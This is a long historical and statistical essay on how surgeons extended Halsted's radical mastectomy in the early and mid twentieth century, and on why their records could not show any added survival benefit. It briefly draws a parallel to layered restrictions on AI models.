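# Extended mastectomy and layered AI restrictions: adding interventions without proof of added benefit

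## Halsted's radical mastectomy and the question of added benefit

Radical mastectomy treats breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. William Stewart Halsted, professor of surgery at Johns Hopkins University, published his results with it in 1894, and it remained the usual treatment into the 1970s. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, some surgeons removed more lymph nodes and more of the chest wall, because their theory of how the cancer spreads led them to expect more cures. Randomised trials later found no overall gain in survival from the extra surgery, and surgeons gave it up. Since 2025, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models have been adding restrictions to them, often on top of earlier ones, because they expect this to prevent harm. Both histories raise the questions of how to find out whether an intervention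 adds anything to those already in place, and what to do when nobody has found out.

### How breast cancer spreads, and what Halsted believed

Lymph is fluid that drains from the body's tissues through fine vessels, and lymph nodes are small organs along those vessels that filter it. Most of the lymph from the breast drains to the nodes of the armpit, and some drains to the internal mammary nodes, which lie behind the ribs along the edge of the breastbone. Cancer cells from a breast tumour can take either path and grow in the nodes they reach. They can also enter the blood and settle in the bones, lungs or liver, which doctors call distant spread or metastasis.

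A local recurrence is cancer that comes back at or near the site of the operation. It can be painful and hard to treat, but the distant deposits cause most of the deaths. An operation can therefore reduce local recurrence without improving survival, the share of patients still alive after a given number of years.

Halsted held that breast cancer spreads outward in a fixed order. Primary Care Notebook's *Halsted's theory* describes cells leaving the tumour and stopping at the first lymph node in the chain, which acts as a filter. The cancer can pass to the next node only after it has overwhelmed the first. Spread through the blood comes later, according to the account of the theory in *The Changing Face of Mastectomy (from Mutilation to Aid to Breast Reconstruction)* (Zurrida, Bassi and colleagues, 2011). If the theory is right, all of the cancer is within a surgeon's reach for a time. Removing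 more tissue and nodes would then let a single operation cure more patients, and any group of nodes left in place could cause the operation to fail.

The theory also explains why Halsted removed the chest muscle. Besides the cancer's frequent invasion of the chest wall, Zurrida and colleagues cite the lymph vessels that run straight through the larger chest muscle and the belief among surgeons of the time that it was anatomically impossible to clear the armpit completely with the muscles in the way. Halsted wanted to remove everything in one piece to avoid cutting through cancerous tissue and spreading cancer cells into the wound.

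In March 1895 the surgeon W. M. Barclay, in *Surgery*, a review of recent papers, described Heidenhain's 1889 finding that cancer had often entered the sheet of tissue over the chest muscle even where the breast above it was not stuck down. Barclay also noted that lymph vessels ran from the inner edge of the breast to the breastbone, and probably on to the nodes inside the chest. Anyone who accepted the theory and knew this anatomy could see that Halsted's operation left a route by which cancer could spread.

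The older view had been much bleaker. Retsky, Demicheli and colleagues (2010), in *Surgery Triggers Outgrowth of Latent Distant Disease in Breast Cancer*, collect the opinions of nineteenth-century surgeons, among them James Paget, who lost 10 per cent of 235 patients to the operation itself and thought a permanent cure so improbable that surgeons should not hope for it in any single case. Hayes Agnew in the United States operated only for the moral effect on the patient. Halsted's theory gave surgeons a reason to think that their predecessors had failed because they had cut too little. (Bernard Fisher, an American surgeon of the next century, argued instead that the cancer has usually reached distant organs before anyone operates.)

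### The 1894 series

In *The Results of Operations for the Cure of Cancer of the Breast* (1894), Halsted reported on fifty operations at the Johns Hopkins Hospital between June 1889 and January 1894. As Barclay described the technique, Halsted cut around the breast and down through the fat to the muscle, then detached the larger chest muscle from the ribs, the collarbone and the upper arm. He lifted the whole mass off the chest, divided the smaller muscle beneath, and dissected the contents of the armpit away from the great vein "with the sharpest possible knife". The paper made this operation famous, but it also proposed widening it. Halsted advised clearing the nodes above the collarbone in almost every case, since he had found cancer there in at least five of the fifty women. Barclay remarked that Halsted gave no details of how to do this.

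According to Arizona State University's summary of *The Results of Operations for the Cure of Cancer of the Breast*, three of the fifty women had a local recurrence and eight more had what Halsted called a "regionary" one. Of those eight, three had a second operation and lived, four died, and one was still alive with an inoperable tumour in her thigh bone. Among the 46 women whose later course Halsted could judge, 93 per cent had no local recurrence and 73 per cent had neither kind. Eleven recurrences among 46 women would leave 76 per cent with neither, so the counts and percentages do not quite agree. No woman died from the operation, either in this series or in 26 further operations that Halsted excluded as incomplete.

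Halsted's recurrence rate was 6 per cent counting only local recurrences, and 27 per cent counting "regionary" ones as well. Barclay took "regionary" to mean deposits in the skin at some distance from the incision, while the Arizona State University summary defines it as a return somewhere else in the body. Halsted argued that a surgeon could not be held responsible for cancer that grew from invisible deposits outside the field of operation. Barclay thought that separating the two kinds "rather obscures the comparison" with other surgeons, who had not done so.

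Barclay preferred to count the patients who were well two years or more after surgery. Halsted had eighteen women with that much follow-up. Nine were well, four of them for three years or longer.

Later writers have given other numbers. Within months of Barclay's review, Herman Mynter's *Remarks on Cancer of the Breast* told readers in Buffalo that Halsted's latest statistics showed "a cure of 94 per cent". Mynter was counting the absence of a local recurrence as a cure, though he conceded that the cases might be too recent for reliable statistics. Zurrida and colleagues, citing the 1894 paper, credit Halsted with a local recurrence rate of 3 per cent after three years and a five-year survival of 40 per cent. But a series that began in the middle of 1889 and reached print in November 1894 could have contained only a handful of women with five years of follow-up. *Progress in Local Treatment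 of Breast Cancer*, a narrative review, includes the internal mammary nodes among the tissues that Halsted proposed to remove, but Barclay's description has no such step. The figures in Barclay and in the Arizona State University summary agree with each other and fit the dates, so they are the ones to rely on.

### Why fewer local recurrences did not establish longer survival

Halsted's results on local control looked very good. *De-Escalating the Management of In Situ and Invasive Breast Cancer* (Angarita, Brumer and colleagues, 2022) puts local recurrence at 50 to 85 per cent in earlier series and 6 per cent in his. Even if the fairer figure for his patients is 27 per cent, the gap is wide. It mattered to patients because far fewer of them died with a tumour breaking through the chest wall, as The New York Review of Books points out in an account of Halsted's later reports.

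Halsted's series could not show whether the operation made women live longer, because a patient could die of cancer without a local recurrence. The Scientist reports that his first patient, a 38-year-old identified as L.S., had the operation in 1889 and died of cancer in the other breast less than two years later. If cancer cells have already spread to other organs before surgery, a wider operation can prevent local recurrence without extending the patient's life.

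The follow-up was also short. Surgeons of the day relied on the German surgeon Richard von Volkmann's rule that a patient without recurrence after three years was almost certainly cured. Barclay observed that Halsted and others had already seen patients whose cancer came back after three or four years. Three years is also not much longer than the median survival of untreated patients, as The Scientist notes, so many women would have been alive at that point without an operation.

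Halsted had no comparison group of similar women who had a smaller operation at the same hospital in the same years. He had only other surgeons' published series, whose patients differed from his in unrecorded ways. Barclay's review contains one such comparison. The London surgeon Watson Cheyne cleared the armpit but removed only a thin layer of the chest muscle. Of fifteen women he had operated on more than two years earlier, ten (67 per cent) were well, compared with 50 per cent of Halsted's eighteen. Chance could easily produce such a difference in groups this small, and Cheyne's patients may have had smaller tumours, so the comparison is not evidence that the lesser operation was better. But it was about the nearest thing to a test of removing the muscle, and it did not support doing so.

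Longer series had the same problem. In 1907 Halsted reported that 75 (36 per cent) of the 210 patients he had followed for three years or more were still alive. In the same year Swain (1907), in *Surgery*, discussed the results of the Massachusetts General Hospital, where surgeons counted 20.9 per cent of their attempts at a radical cure as successes. These figures do not show that Halsted was the better surgeon, because the two hospitals measured different things over different periods. Swain also reported that outcomes depended heavily on how far the cancer had advanced, and that women with ulcerated tumours or nodes the surgeon could feel did distinctly worse. A hospital that received earlier cases would therefore show better figures whatever its surgeons did. English (1908), in *The Results of Operations for Cancer of the Breast*, attributed the rising number of cures partly to better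 operations and partly to patients coming to surgery at a much earlier stage. Because both changed at once, the hospital totals could not show how much each had contributed to the improvement.

Some contemporaries doubted that the operation's added benefit had been proved. *The Treatment of Mammary Cancer*, an unsigned editorial of April 1898, put recoveries after ordinary removal of the breast at 10 to 18 per cent and the rate claimed for Halsted's operation at 40 per cent, but called it "scarcely proved" that the improvement made up for the higher mortality. Such doubts did not slow the operation's spread. Bland (1981), in *The Halsted Mastectomy*, suggests that rivalry may explain its popularity better than science does, because it put American surgeons ahead of general practitioners at home and leading German surgeons abroad. That may be so, but a surgeon with no such motive who had watched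 patients die of tumours growing back in the scar would also have found the operation hard to reject.

### Total effect and marginal benefit

The question in the 1898 editorial is about marginal benefit, the improvement an intervention adds to what existing interventions already achieve. This can be zero even when the treatment as a whole saves many lives.

Suppose 100 women have breast cancer, and all of them will die of it within ten years without treatment. In 30, the cancer is only in the breast. In 20, it has spread only to the armpit nodes. In the other 50, it has already reached distant organs, and no operation can save them. Fifteen of these 50 also have cancer in the internal mammary nodes.

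| What the surgeon removes | Women alive after ten years | Added by the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| The breast | 30 | 30 |
| The breast and the armpit nodes | 50 | 20 |
| The breast, the armpit nodes and the internal mammary nodes | 50 | 0 |

A surgeon who performs only the widest operation sees half of the patients survive a disease that would have killed them all, and can rightly be proud of that. But the last step, removing the internal mammary nodes, has saved none of them. It may still appear to work. If the cancer in the nodes would have grown out beside the breastbone in ten of those fifteen women, removing it spares them a local recurrence, which has some value, but they still die of the distant deposits.

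The step also has harms, and all 100 women are exposed to them. After Halsted's operation, some patients could not raise an arm high enough to dress their hair. Zurrida and colleagues describe swelling of the arm as nearly universal and chronic pain as an important consequence. Halsted thought disability trivial compared with death, and wrote that his patients, whose average age was 55, were "no longer very active members of society". That comparison makes sense only if the step prevents deaths, which nobody had established.

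Measuring the marginal benefit of the last step requires comparing patients who had it with patients who had everything except that step. A retrospective comparison uses past records, in which doctors chose each patient's treatment. It can mislead because doctors may choose treatments for reasons related to the patient's chance of survival. Suppose surgeons give the widest operation to 40 of the 100 women, mostly those with small tumours, and surgery can cure 28 of them. Then 28 of 40 (70 per cent) survive after the widest operation, and 22 of 60 (37 per cent) survive after the smaller one. The records show a large advantage for the widest operation, even though its extra step had no effect on survival.

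A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by luck. With 50 women in each group, about 25 would survive in both, and the false advantage would disappear. But in groups that small, luck will often separate the survival rates by ten percentage points in either direction, so a trial of this size could easily miss a real gain of five points. Researchers who find no difference therefore have to state how large a difference their trial could have detected.

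The same terms apply to AI models. A restriction is any measure that limits what a model will do, or for whom, after its developer releases it. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, limit access to approved users, or run the model alongside a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers as dangerous. When several restrictions act on the same requests, each is a layer, and its marginal benefit is the harm it prevents that the other layers would not. Its drawbacks include false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks, such as a student's question about how a vaccine works.

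## How surgeons extended the operation, 1900s to 1950s

### The nodes above the collarbone

Halsted himself was the first to extend the operation. Lymph from the armpit drains upwards to the nodes above the collarbone, so by his theory the cancer would spread there next. In 1894 he advised removing these nodes in almost every case, and by 1898 his rule was to "operate on the neck in every case", as Barclay reported in a second review in December 1899.

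The evidence was that Halsted had found cancer under the microscope in 23 of 67 neck operations (34 per cent), and he had not finished checking the tissue from another 14. But 14 of the 67 operations were on women who had developed neck nodes that a surgeon could feel after they had lost the breast. The proportion was probably lower among women without such nodes. In London, Watson Cheyne had hardly ever seen cancer return above the collarbone, and he cleared the neck only if he could feel enlarged nodes there or found them along the vessels leading up to it.

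The full operation now took two to four hours. Halsted stripped the great veins of the armpit and neck clean, and removed so much skin that he had to cover the wound with a graft at least as large as a hand, taken from the thigh. In an unsigned *Book Review* of the time, the reviewer was "appalled" by how radical this was, but called the results far better than any before. Swain warned in 1907 that clearing the neck raised the operation's mortality.

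*Surgery for Breast Cancer*, a US report of 1981, states that Halsted "soon abandoned" the neck operation because it did not improve long-term survival. "Soon" is misleading, since Swain described him as still doing it in most cases in 1907. By then Halsted left it out for hopeless cases and some less aggressive tumours. His results suggest why he might have lost faith in it. He counted three years without recurrence as a cure, and claimed to cure 85 per cent of women with no cancer in the armpit or neck, 31 per cent of those with cancer in the armpit only, and 10 per cent of those with cancer in both. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* cites a series from the same period in which three of 40 women with cancer in the neck nodes survived.

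### Sampson Handley and the nodes behind the ribs

The internal mammary nodes were harder to reach. In 1898 Halsted mentioned that his house surgeon, H. W. Cushing, had cleared the space behind the breastbone in three women whose cancer had come back. Halsted expected surgeons to start doing this at some first operations "in the near future", but nobody seems to have taken up the idea for two decades, according to *Invasion of the Internal Mammary Lymph Glands in Carcinoma of the Breast* (Handley and Thackray, 1947).

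Sampson Handley, a surgeon at the Middlesex Hospital in London, became interested in these nodes through a different theory. *Cancer of the Breast and Its Operative Treatment* (1907), a review of his book of the same name, describes his view that breast cancer spreads mainly by growing along the fine lymph vessels in all directions, regardless of which way the lymph flows. If so, it could grow towards the breastbone as well as the armpit.

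By 1922 he had explored the space behind the breastbone in six patients. He found nodes in two of them, and both contained cancer. He still thought the disease reached these nodes later and less regularly than it reached the armpit. Five years later he had changed his mind, because he had seen so many recurrences at the inner ends of the spaces between the ribs. In one patient they appeared one after another, from the top down, until she died twelve years after her mastectomy.

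Accounts differ on what he did about it. Zurrida and colleagues write that from 1920 he removed the internal mammary nodes in an extended radical mastectomy and also put radium needles between the ribs. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* credits him with a short-lived operation to remove the nodes. Handley and Thackray mention only the six explorations and the radium tubes he buried between the ribs during the mastectomy. Their account is probably the most reliable, because that Handley was his son Richard, who worked at the same hospital, so radium was probably the main treatment.

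Radium gives off radiation that kills the tissue close to it. H. S. Souttar's *Radium and Its Surgical Applications* described how another London surgeon, Geoffrey Keynes, used it to treat breast cancer. Keynes put forty to fifty radium needles around the breast, armpit and collarbone, including one in each of the upper five spaces between the ribs, and took them all out after seven to nine days. The needles sometimes caused a slight infection, but the treatment left the chest wall in place.

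### Counting the nodes with cancer

In 1938 Richard Handley and a colleague, R. W. Scarff, traced what had happened to 172 patients over the ten years after radical mastectomy. Among those with no cancer in the armpit nodes, 25 per cent died of a recurrence within five years, and deaths continued at about the same rate for the next five. By Halsted's theory these women should have been cured. Handley suspected that their cancer had left the breast through the internal mammary nodes, which nobody had examined.

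He and A. C. Thackray therefore studied five women who had undergone radical mastectomy. They examined one internal mammary node from each woman, taken from the space below the second rib, where such a node is almost always present. Four of the five nodes contained cancer, and in two of those four women the armpit was free of cancer. In one case, the piece of tissue was so small that the surgeon took it for fat until he saw it under the microscope.

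They proposed sampling this node at every radical mastectomy, to improve the prognosis and to direct radiotherapy. They called removing the whole chain "clearly not feasible", because even a surgeon who opened every space between the ribs might leave cancerous lymph vessels behind the rib cartilages. Handley later examined 150 patients and found cancer in the internal mammary nodes of 33 per cent, according to Zurrida and colleagues. George Crile (1971), in *Treatment of cancer of the breast*, wrote that this work led surgeons to advocate what he called ultraradical mastectomy. Crile was a critic of radical surgery, but others give the same account.

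In Copenhagen, the surgeons Andreassen, Dahl-Iversen and Sørensen examined the nodes they removed as they extended the operation. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* describes four series of patients. In the first, they removed the nodes above the collarbone as well as those in the armpit from 98 women. Surgeons had felt no enlarged nodes above the collarbone in any of these women before the operation, but 17 had cancer in those nodes when they were examined under a microscope.

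The report gives this as 33 per cent, which cannot be a share of all 98 women, because 17 of 98 is 17 per cent. For 17 to be 33 per cent, the group must have numbered 51 or 52. All 17 had stage II disease, meaning cancer that had reached the armpit, so the 33 per cent is probably the share among women with cancer in the armpit nodes. The Edinburgh radiotherapist Robert McWhirter gave the same figure for that group in *The Principles of Treatment by Radiotherapy in Breast Carcinoma* (1950). The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to clear the neck routinely. Across all 98 women, about one in six had cancer there, and the published figure is twice as high because it leaves out the women at low risk.

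In the second Copenhagen series, of 53 women, the surgeons removed the internal mammary nodes instead of those in the neck. Of the women with cancer in the armpit nodes, 24 per cent also had it in the internal mammary nodes. In the third series, of 76 women, the surgeons removed all three groups of nodes and found cancer in the internal mammary nodes twice as often, partly because they had changed their technique. How often surgeons find cancer in these nodes therefore depends on how thoroughly they remove them, and the early counts may have been too low. No woman in any of the series had cancer in the neck nodes without also having it in the armpit. That fits Halsted's idea that cancer spreads in order from one group of nodes to the next, at least on this route.

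### The widest operations

By the early 1950s, surgeons in several countries were removing the internal mammary nodes. Zurrida and colleagues write that Mario Margottini in Italy and the Copenhagen group did this without opening the pleura, the membrane that surrounds the lung. Owen Wangensteen in the United States went through the breastbone and also removed the nodes above the collarbone.

These surgeons could point to Richard Handley's findings, and they were also frustrated with the existing operation. Stanley Burns, in *Dr. Halsted’s Breast Amputation Specimens, Johns Hopkins Hospital, 1894*, writes that survival stopped improving in the 1920s and did not change for two decades, and he presents the wider operations as an attempt to do better. The historian Barron Lerner, in *The Annals of Extreme Surgery*, writes that American surgeons also returned from the battlefields of the Second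 World War optimistic about what large operations could achieve. They had little else to offer, because chemotherapy was not yet in wide use.

Handley and Thackray had warned that removing even a single node might tear the pleura, and told the anaesthetist to be ready to keep the lung inflated under pressure. The internal mammary artery and vein run through the same fat as the nodes and could bleed heavily. Surgeons who removed the whole chain worked along much more of the pleura and these vessels.

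Jerome Urban, at Memorial Hospital in New York, published the best-known version with H. W. Baker in 1952. He performed a radical mastectomy and, in the same block of tissue, removed the internal mammary nodes and the rib cartilages and muscles between the ribs that covered them. Removing the cartilages dealt with Handley and Thackray's objection that lymph vessels behind them would stay in place. The operation took four to five hours and left a hole in the chest wall, which Urban closed with a graft of fascia lata, the tough sheet of tissue along the outside of the thigh. He used the operation for invasive tumours in the centre or inner half of the breast, the part nearest to the internal mammary nodes.

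Urban and Baker reported "approximately the same morbidity and mortality" after the extended operation as after radical mastectomy. But some surgeons considered the extended operation massive and disabling, according to *Surgery for Breast Cancer*. The surgeon Oliver Cope gave its harms as one reason most of his colleagues had dropped it. Crile wrote that complications mounted and the arm often swelled when surgeons combined radical or ultraradical operations with radiation. Both descriptions may be honest, because Urban operated on selected patients at a specialist hospital, where an operation can be much safer than in ordinary practice.

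Writers call several operations super-radical, including Urban's. Lerner uses the name for operations that removed parts of the breastbone and rib cage. In a comparison described in the 1981 report, the surgeon Eduardo Caceres used "supraradical" for an operation that removed the internal mammary nodes and the chest wall over them but left the nodes above the collarbone. Two series of "super-radical" mastectomies may therefore involve different operations.

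Some surgeons went further when cancer had spread into the arm. They at times removed the arm and the entire shoulder, an operation Lerner calls a forequarter amputation. They were treating disease that had visibly spread, whereas Urban and the Copenhagen group were mostly looking for deposits that could be seen only under a microscope. The node counts covered the neck and chest, so they did not support amputation.

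### From finding cancer to saving lives

Radical mastectomy leaves the internal mammary nodes in place, and in as many as a third of patients they contain cancer. Surgeons who favored removing these nodes reasoned that any cancer left behind would grow and spread, so taking it out should save lives.

The conclusion follows only if the disease has not already spread beyond the nodes. In the earlier example of 100 women, everyone with cancer in these nodes also had distant deposits. The share of patients that an extra step can save is therefore at most the share with cancer in those nodes, multiplied by the share of *those* women who have no cancer beyond the surgeon's reach. The node counts measured the first share but not the second.

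Halsted's results allow a rough guess at the second number for the neck nodes. He found cancer there in 34 per cent of his neck operations, and claimed to have cured 10 per cent of those women, judged at three years. That is about three cures for every hundred women who had the neck operation. This estimate is generous, because 34 per cent is probably too high, three years is too short to establish a cure, and some of the three might have lived without the neck operation. Any deaths from the longer surgery would also have to be subtracted.

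In 1898 the New Orleans surgeon Rudolph Matas argued in *Remarks on the Operative Treatment of Cancer of the Breast* that surgeons could not remove every route of spread. They would have to clear the nodes at the front and back of the chest and then deal with the veins, which were "just as likely to serve as avenues of dissemination as the lymph-tracts". Matas thought that surgery had nearly reached its limit and that patients would gain more from earlier diagnosis. In *The Prognosis of Carcinoma of the Breast*, Patey and Dyson (1948), who worked at Richard Handley's hospital, wrote that cancer found in the armpit nodes had probably already spread beyond the local area, and that most patients with it there would die of the disease.

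The first patient in Handley and Thackray's paper, a woman of 64, died eleven days after her mastectomy. The post-mortem showed cancer in the internal mammary node and a small deposit in her right lung, so removing the node would not have saved her.

Still, surgeons had reason to extend the operation. Halsted had reported three-year cures in 31 per cent of women with cancer in the armpit but not the neck, so some patients could be cured even after cancer had reached a lymph node. Two of Handley and Thackray's five patients had cancer in the internal mammary node and none in the armpit. In women like these, an ordinary radical mastectomy would have removed healthy nodes and left the diseased ones. If the cancer had gone no further, the extended operation could have saved them.

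The deaths among women whose armpit nodes were clear of cancer did not settle the matter either, since they would be expected whether the cancer had spread through the internal mammary nodes or through the blood. Counting more nodes could not distinguish these explanations, so surgeons needed to compare how long women lived with and without the extra surgery.

### How common the extended operations were

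Some recent medical papers give the impression that most women with breast cancer had one of these operations. *Radical chest wall resection and modified reconstruction technique*, a case report from 2019, describes extended radical mastectomy as the "standard operation until 1970". *Radiotherapy of MRI-detected involved internal mammary lymph nodes in breast cancer* (2017) has surgeons "routinely" removing the internal mammary nodes in the 1950s. American figures do not support this. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* reproduces a review by the American College of Surgeons of 15,132 cases from 1972:

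| Surgery | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| Removal of the tumour only | 3.4% |
| Removal of the breast only | 11.5% |
| Removal of the breast with armpit nodes | 6.4% |
| Modified radical mastectomy (leaving one or both chest muscles) | 26.2% |
| Radical mastectomy | 45.3% |
| Radical mastectomy with a sample of the internal mammary nodes | 1.5% |
| Extended radical mastectomy | 0.3% |

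About 45 women had the extended operation, compared with nearly 6,900 who had the ordinary radical mastectomy. Even the sampling that Handley and Thackray had recommended in 1947 was rare.

The extended operation was in decline by 1972, so these figures alone cannot rule out heavier use in the 1950s. But the same review covers 24,136 cases from 1950 to 1972, and the share there is also 0.2 per cent, both for women whose cancer was still in the breast and for those whose cancer had spread only nearby. Many of these cases date from 1972, so the earlier years count for less than the date range suggests. The figures are also for the United States, and practice in Denmark or Italy may have been different. At Memorial Hospital, Urban's colleagues used his results as their guideline and recommended the extended operation to women with tumours near the nipple or in the inner part of the breast, unless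 they were too old or too ill. In most other American hospitals, the same women would have had Halsted's operation.

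## What surgeons' own records showed, and why they disagreed

By the late 1950s, surgeons who had extended the operation had enough patients to start comparing survival. Some of their records showed no benefit from the extended operations, and others showed a very large one. Many later accounts say that surgeons gave up these operations "after retrospective analysis", which implies that the records showed no benefit, but the phrase seems to come from a remark about a single surgeon.

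### The decision of 1957

*Surgery for Breast Cancer* states that Dahl-Iversen, of the Copenhagen group, gave up the extended operation in 1957, after a retrospective analysis, because he thought its results were no better than those of radical mastectomy. But its reference list gives the source as a 1954 article in *The Lancet*, which cannot document a decision made three years later.

Dahl-Iversen would also have had little to analyse in 1957. The Copenhagen surgeons began removing all three groups of nodes in 1951, so he could have followed those women for about six years at most. He kept studying the operation and published on it with T. Tobiassen in 1963 and, under the same title, in 1969. These dates suggest that he had not settled the question by then, but they do not prove that he was still performing the operation, since ten-year results for a woman he operated on in 1957 could not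 have been available before 1967.

A simpler possible reason for the date is that Dahl-Iversen stopped when a randomised trial in Copenhagen had all its patients. Kaae, Jensen and Mouridsen describe the trial, which compared the extended operation with removal of the breast alone followed by radiotherapy. It enrolled 666 women between November 1951 and December 1957, and its surgeons used Dahl-Iversen's method.

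Other writers explain the end of the operation differently. Plesca, Bordea and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of radical mastectomy for breast cancer*, mention its complications and small benefit, citing a 1964 paper by Urban, but no retrospective analysis. *Optimal radiotherapy for patients with internal mammary lymph node metastasis* attributes the change to trials that found no gain in survival and to the surgery's risks. *Internal mammary lymph node recurrence* dates the operation's end to the 1970s. The usual phrase therefore describes at most one surgeon's decision, and even that decision is poorly documented.

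### Caceres: a small difference and a wide margin

Eduardo Caceres's retrospective comparison is more useful because *Surgery for Breast Cancer* reprints the number of patients and survivors in each group. Caceres compared 113 women who had a radical mastectomy with 425 who had the extended operation.

| | Alive after radical mastectomy | Alive after extended operation | Difference (percentage points) |
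|---|---|---|---|
| **Five years** | | | |
| No cancer in the armpit nodes | 32 of 43 (74.4%) | 153 of 184 (83.2%) | +8.7 |
| Cancer in the armpit nodes | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 106 of 241 (44.0%) | −3.2 |
| All women | 65 of 113 (57.5%) | 259 of 425 (60.9%) | +3.4 |
| **Ten years** | | | |
| No cancer in the armpit nodes | 28 of 43 (65.1%) | 35 of 52 (67.3%) | +2.2 |
| Cancer in the armpit nodes | 22 of 70 (31.4%) | 19 of 77 (24.7%) | −6.8 |
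| All women | 50 of 113 (44.2%) | 54 of 129 (41.9%) | −2.4 |

At five years the women who had the extended operation had done slightly better, but they had also started with a better outlook. Cancer had reached the armpit in 57 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent of the women who had a radical mastectomy.

To correct for this, suppose that 42 per cent of the women in each group had no cancer in the armpit and 58 per cent did, as among all 538 women together. Applying each group's survival rates to that mix gives five-year survival of 58.7 per cent after radical mastectomy and 60.5 per cent after the extended operation, which reduces the extended operation's advantage from 3.4 points to 1.9. At ten years, the same correction gives 45.6 per cent after radical mastectomy and 42.7 per cent after the extended operation, or 3.0 points lower.

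A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved these results. If a share *p* of *n* women survive, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Adding the variances of the four subgroups, each multiplied by the square of its weight in the mix, gives a variance of 0.00245 for the five-year difference. The square root is 4.95 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that, or 9.7 points, in each direction.

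The five-year data are therefore compatible with anything from 8 more deaths per hundred women to 12 fewer, and the ten-year data with anything from 15 more to 9 fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, as reported, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the operations were equally good. Halsted's figures for the neck nodes suggested a gain of perhaps three lives per hundred operations. Caceres's data could not have distinguished a gain of that size from no gain or from an equal loss.

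The interval also assumes that the groups differed only by luck once the armpit nodes were taken into account, and there is a sign that they differed in other ways. All 113 women in the radical mastectomy group had ten years of follow-up, but only 129 of the 425 in the extended group did, presumably because the rest had their operations more recently. If women were coming to surgery with earlier-stage cancers as time went on, this would have favoured the extended operation at five years. It might also explain why the advantage disappeared at ten years, when the recent patients were no longer counted, although that could also have been luck.

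The date of the data is also puzzling. The report credits the table to a 1959 paper whose title concerns how often cancer reaches the internal mammary nodes. For that paper to contain ten-year results, Caceres would have had to perform 129 extended operations by 1949, three years before Urban published his version. The figures probably come from a later paper. This does not affect the arithmetic, but the original is worth checking before citing the table as evidence available to surgeons in 1959.

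### Oregon: 98 per cent alive after twenty years

A retrospective series from Oregon, published in 1988, had a very different result. It covered operations between 1940 and 1965 on women with tumours larger than two centimetres and no cancer in their lymph nodes. Twenty-year survival was 59.8 per cent among the 70 women who had the standard radical mastectomy and 98.1 per cent among the 78 who had what the study called an ultraradical mastectomy. Eight women had a local recurrence after the standard operation and none after the wider one.

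Chance cannot reasonably explain a gap of 38 points. The study's 95 per cent margins were 14 points either side for the standard operation and 4 for the wider one, so the intervals are 20 points apart. Either the wider operation saved more than a third of these women, or the two groups differed in some other way.

It is hard to see how the operation could have done so much. If the researchers required every node they examined to be clear, then the extra nodes from the ultraradical group were healthy as far as anyone could tell, and taking them out should have made little difference. If they required only the armpit nodes to be clear, some women would have had cancer behind the ribs, and the wider operation might have cured them. But Richard Handley found cancer there in 33 per cent of *all* his patients, and it is less common when the armpit is clear. Even a cure for every such woman would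 not produce a gap of 38 points. Preventing local recurrences would not do it either, because only 8 of the 70 women had one. (The study gives this as 12.4 per cent, but it is 11.4.)

Caceres's figures for women without cancer in the armpit also make a gain of 38 points unlikely. At ten years, the interval for that subgroup runs from 17 points worse with the extended operation to 21 points better. The comparison is loose, since the follow-up was half as long and the tumours may have been smaller, but a real gain that large should have been visible.

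Staging could account for part of the gap, because a pathologist who receives more nodes has more chances to find cancer. Suppose a woman has a clear armpit and a diseased internal mammary node. After the standard operation nobody discovers the diseased node, so she counts as node-negative and lowers that group's survival. After the wider operation the pathologist may find it, and she then drops out of the comparison. The remaining women do better even if the surgery has helped nobody. But staging alone could raise survival from 59.8 to 98.1 per cent only if 39 per cent of the women dropped out and all of them died within twenty years. That share is again higher than Handley's figure for all patients.

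The study's survival figure of 98.1 per cent almost certainly leaves out deaths from other causes, because far more than 2 per cent of middle-aged women die within twenty years. The figure therefore depends on someone deciding, often long afterwards, which deaths were due to breast cancer. It also cannot be a simple share of 78 women, because 76 survivors would be 97.4 per cent and 77 would be 98.7. The researchers must have used a method that allows women to leave the count early. Their margins of error are about what one would expect from 45 to 50 women in each group, so many had probably left by the end.

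Every operation took place at least 22 years before publication, so no woman dropped out of the analysis because her treatment was too recent. Some of those who dropped out will have died of other causes, and the researchers may have lost touch with others. The ultraradical group had about 45 women, so each missed cancer death would raise its measured survival by roughly two percentage points. About 17 missed deaths would explain the whole gap, which seems too many, but a few could have contributed.

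The remaining explanation is selection, but the reported numbers are not enough to test it. Surgeons have good reason to choose younger and fitter women, and women with slow-growing tumours, for a longer and riskier operation. A surgeon who began the wider operation and found that the cancer had spread might do a smaller one instead, which would remove the patient from the ultraradical group. Surgeons may also have done the wider operations mostly in the later years of the 25-year series. Limiting the comparison to tumours above two centimetres would not rule out selection, because one group could still have had mostly three-centimetre tumours and the other mostly six-centimetre ones.

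Survival can differ this much between groups with the same stage for reasons other than treatment. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* describes a comparison by the surgeon Cushman Haagensen and a colleague, Miller, of women who all had the earliest stage in Haagensen's own system. Ten-year survival was 70.2 per cent after radical mastectomy and 39 per cent after removal of the breast alone. But the radical mastectomy patients came from Haagensen's series in New York, while the others were treated in Detroit much earlier, when tumours were much larger. Randomised trials comparing radical mastectomy with the smaller operation plus radiotherapy found differences far smaller than 31 points.

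George Crile, who favoured smaller operations, found the opposite. Among his patients with cancer apparently confined to the breast, 82 per cent survived five years after removal of the breast alone and 71 per cent after radical mastectomy. He had not assigned treatments at random either. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* recounts his complaint that defenders of radical surgery rejected randomised trials for supposed flaws in selection while relying on uncontrolled studies that were far more exposed to the same flaws. He was right, but the objection applies equally to his own figures. In each surgeon's records, patients did better after the operation he already believed in. This can happen without dishonesty if he gives that operation to the patients he thinks will benefit most.

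### Urban's changing record

According to *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, Jerome Urban's first results, published with Baker in 1952, were that patients who had the extended operation had "fewer local recurrences, longer survivals" than those who had a radical mastectomy. The paper's title calls the operation "a new procedure", so any claim about survival in 1952 must have rested on very short follow-up, unless *Surgery for Breast Cancer* attributes a later finding to that paper. The claim about local recurrence is easier to believe, because many recurrences appear early and the operation removes tissue in which some of them grow.

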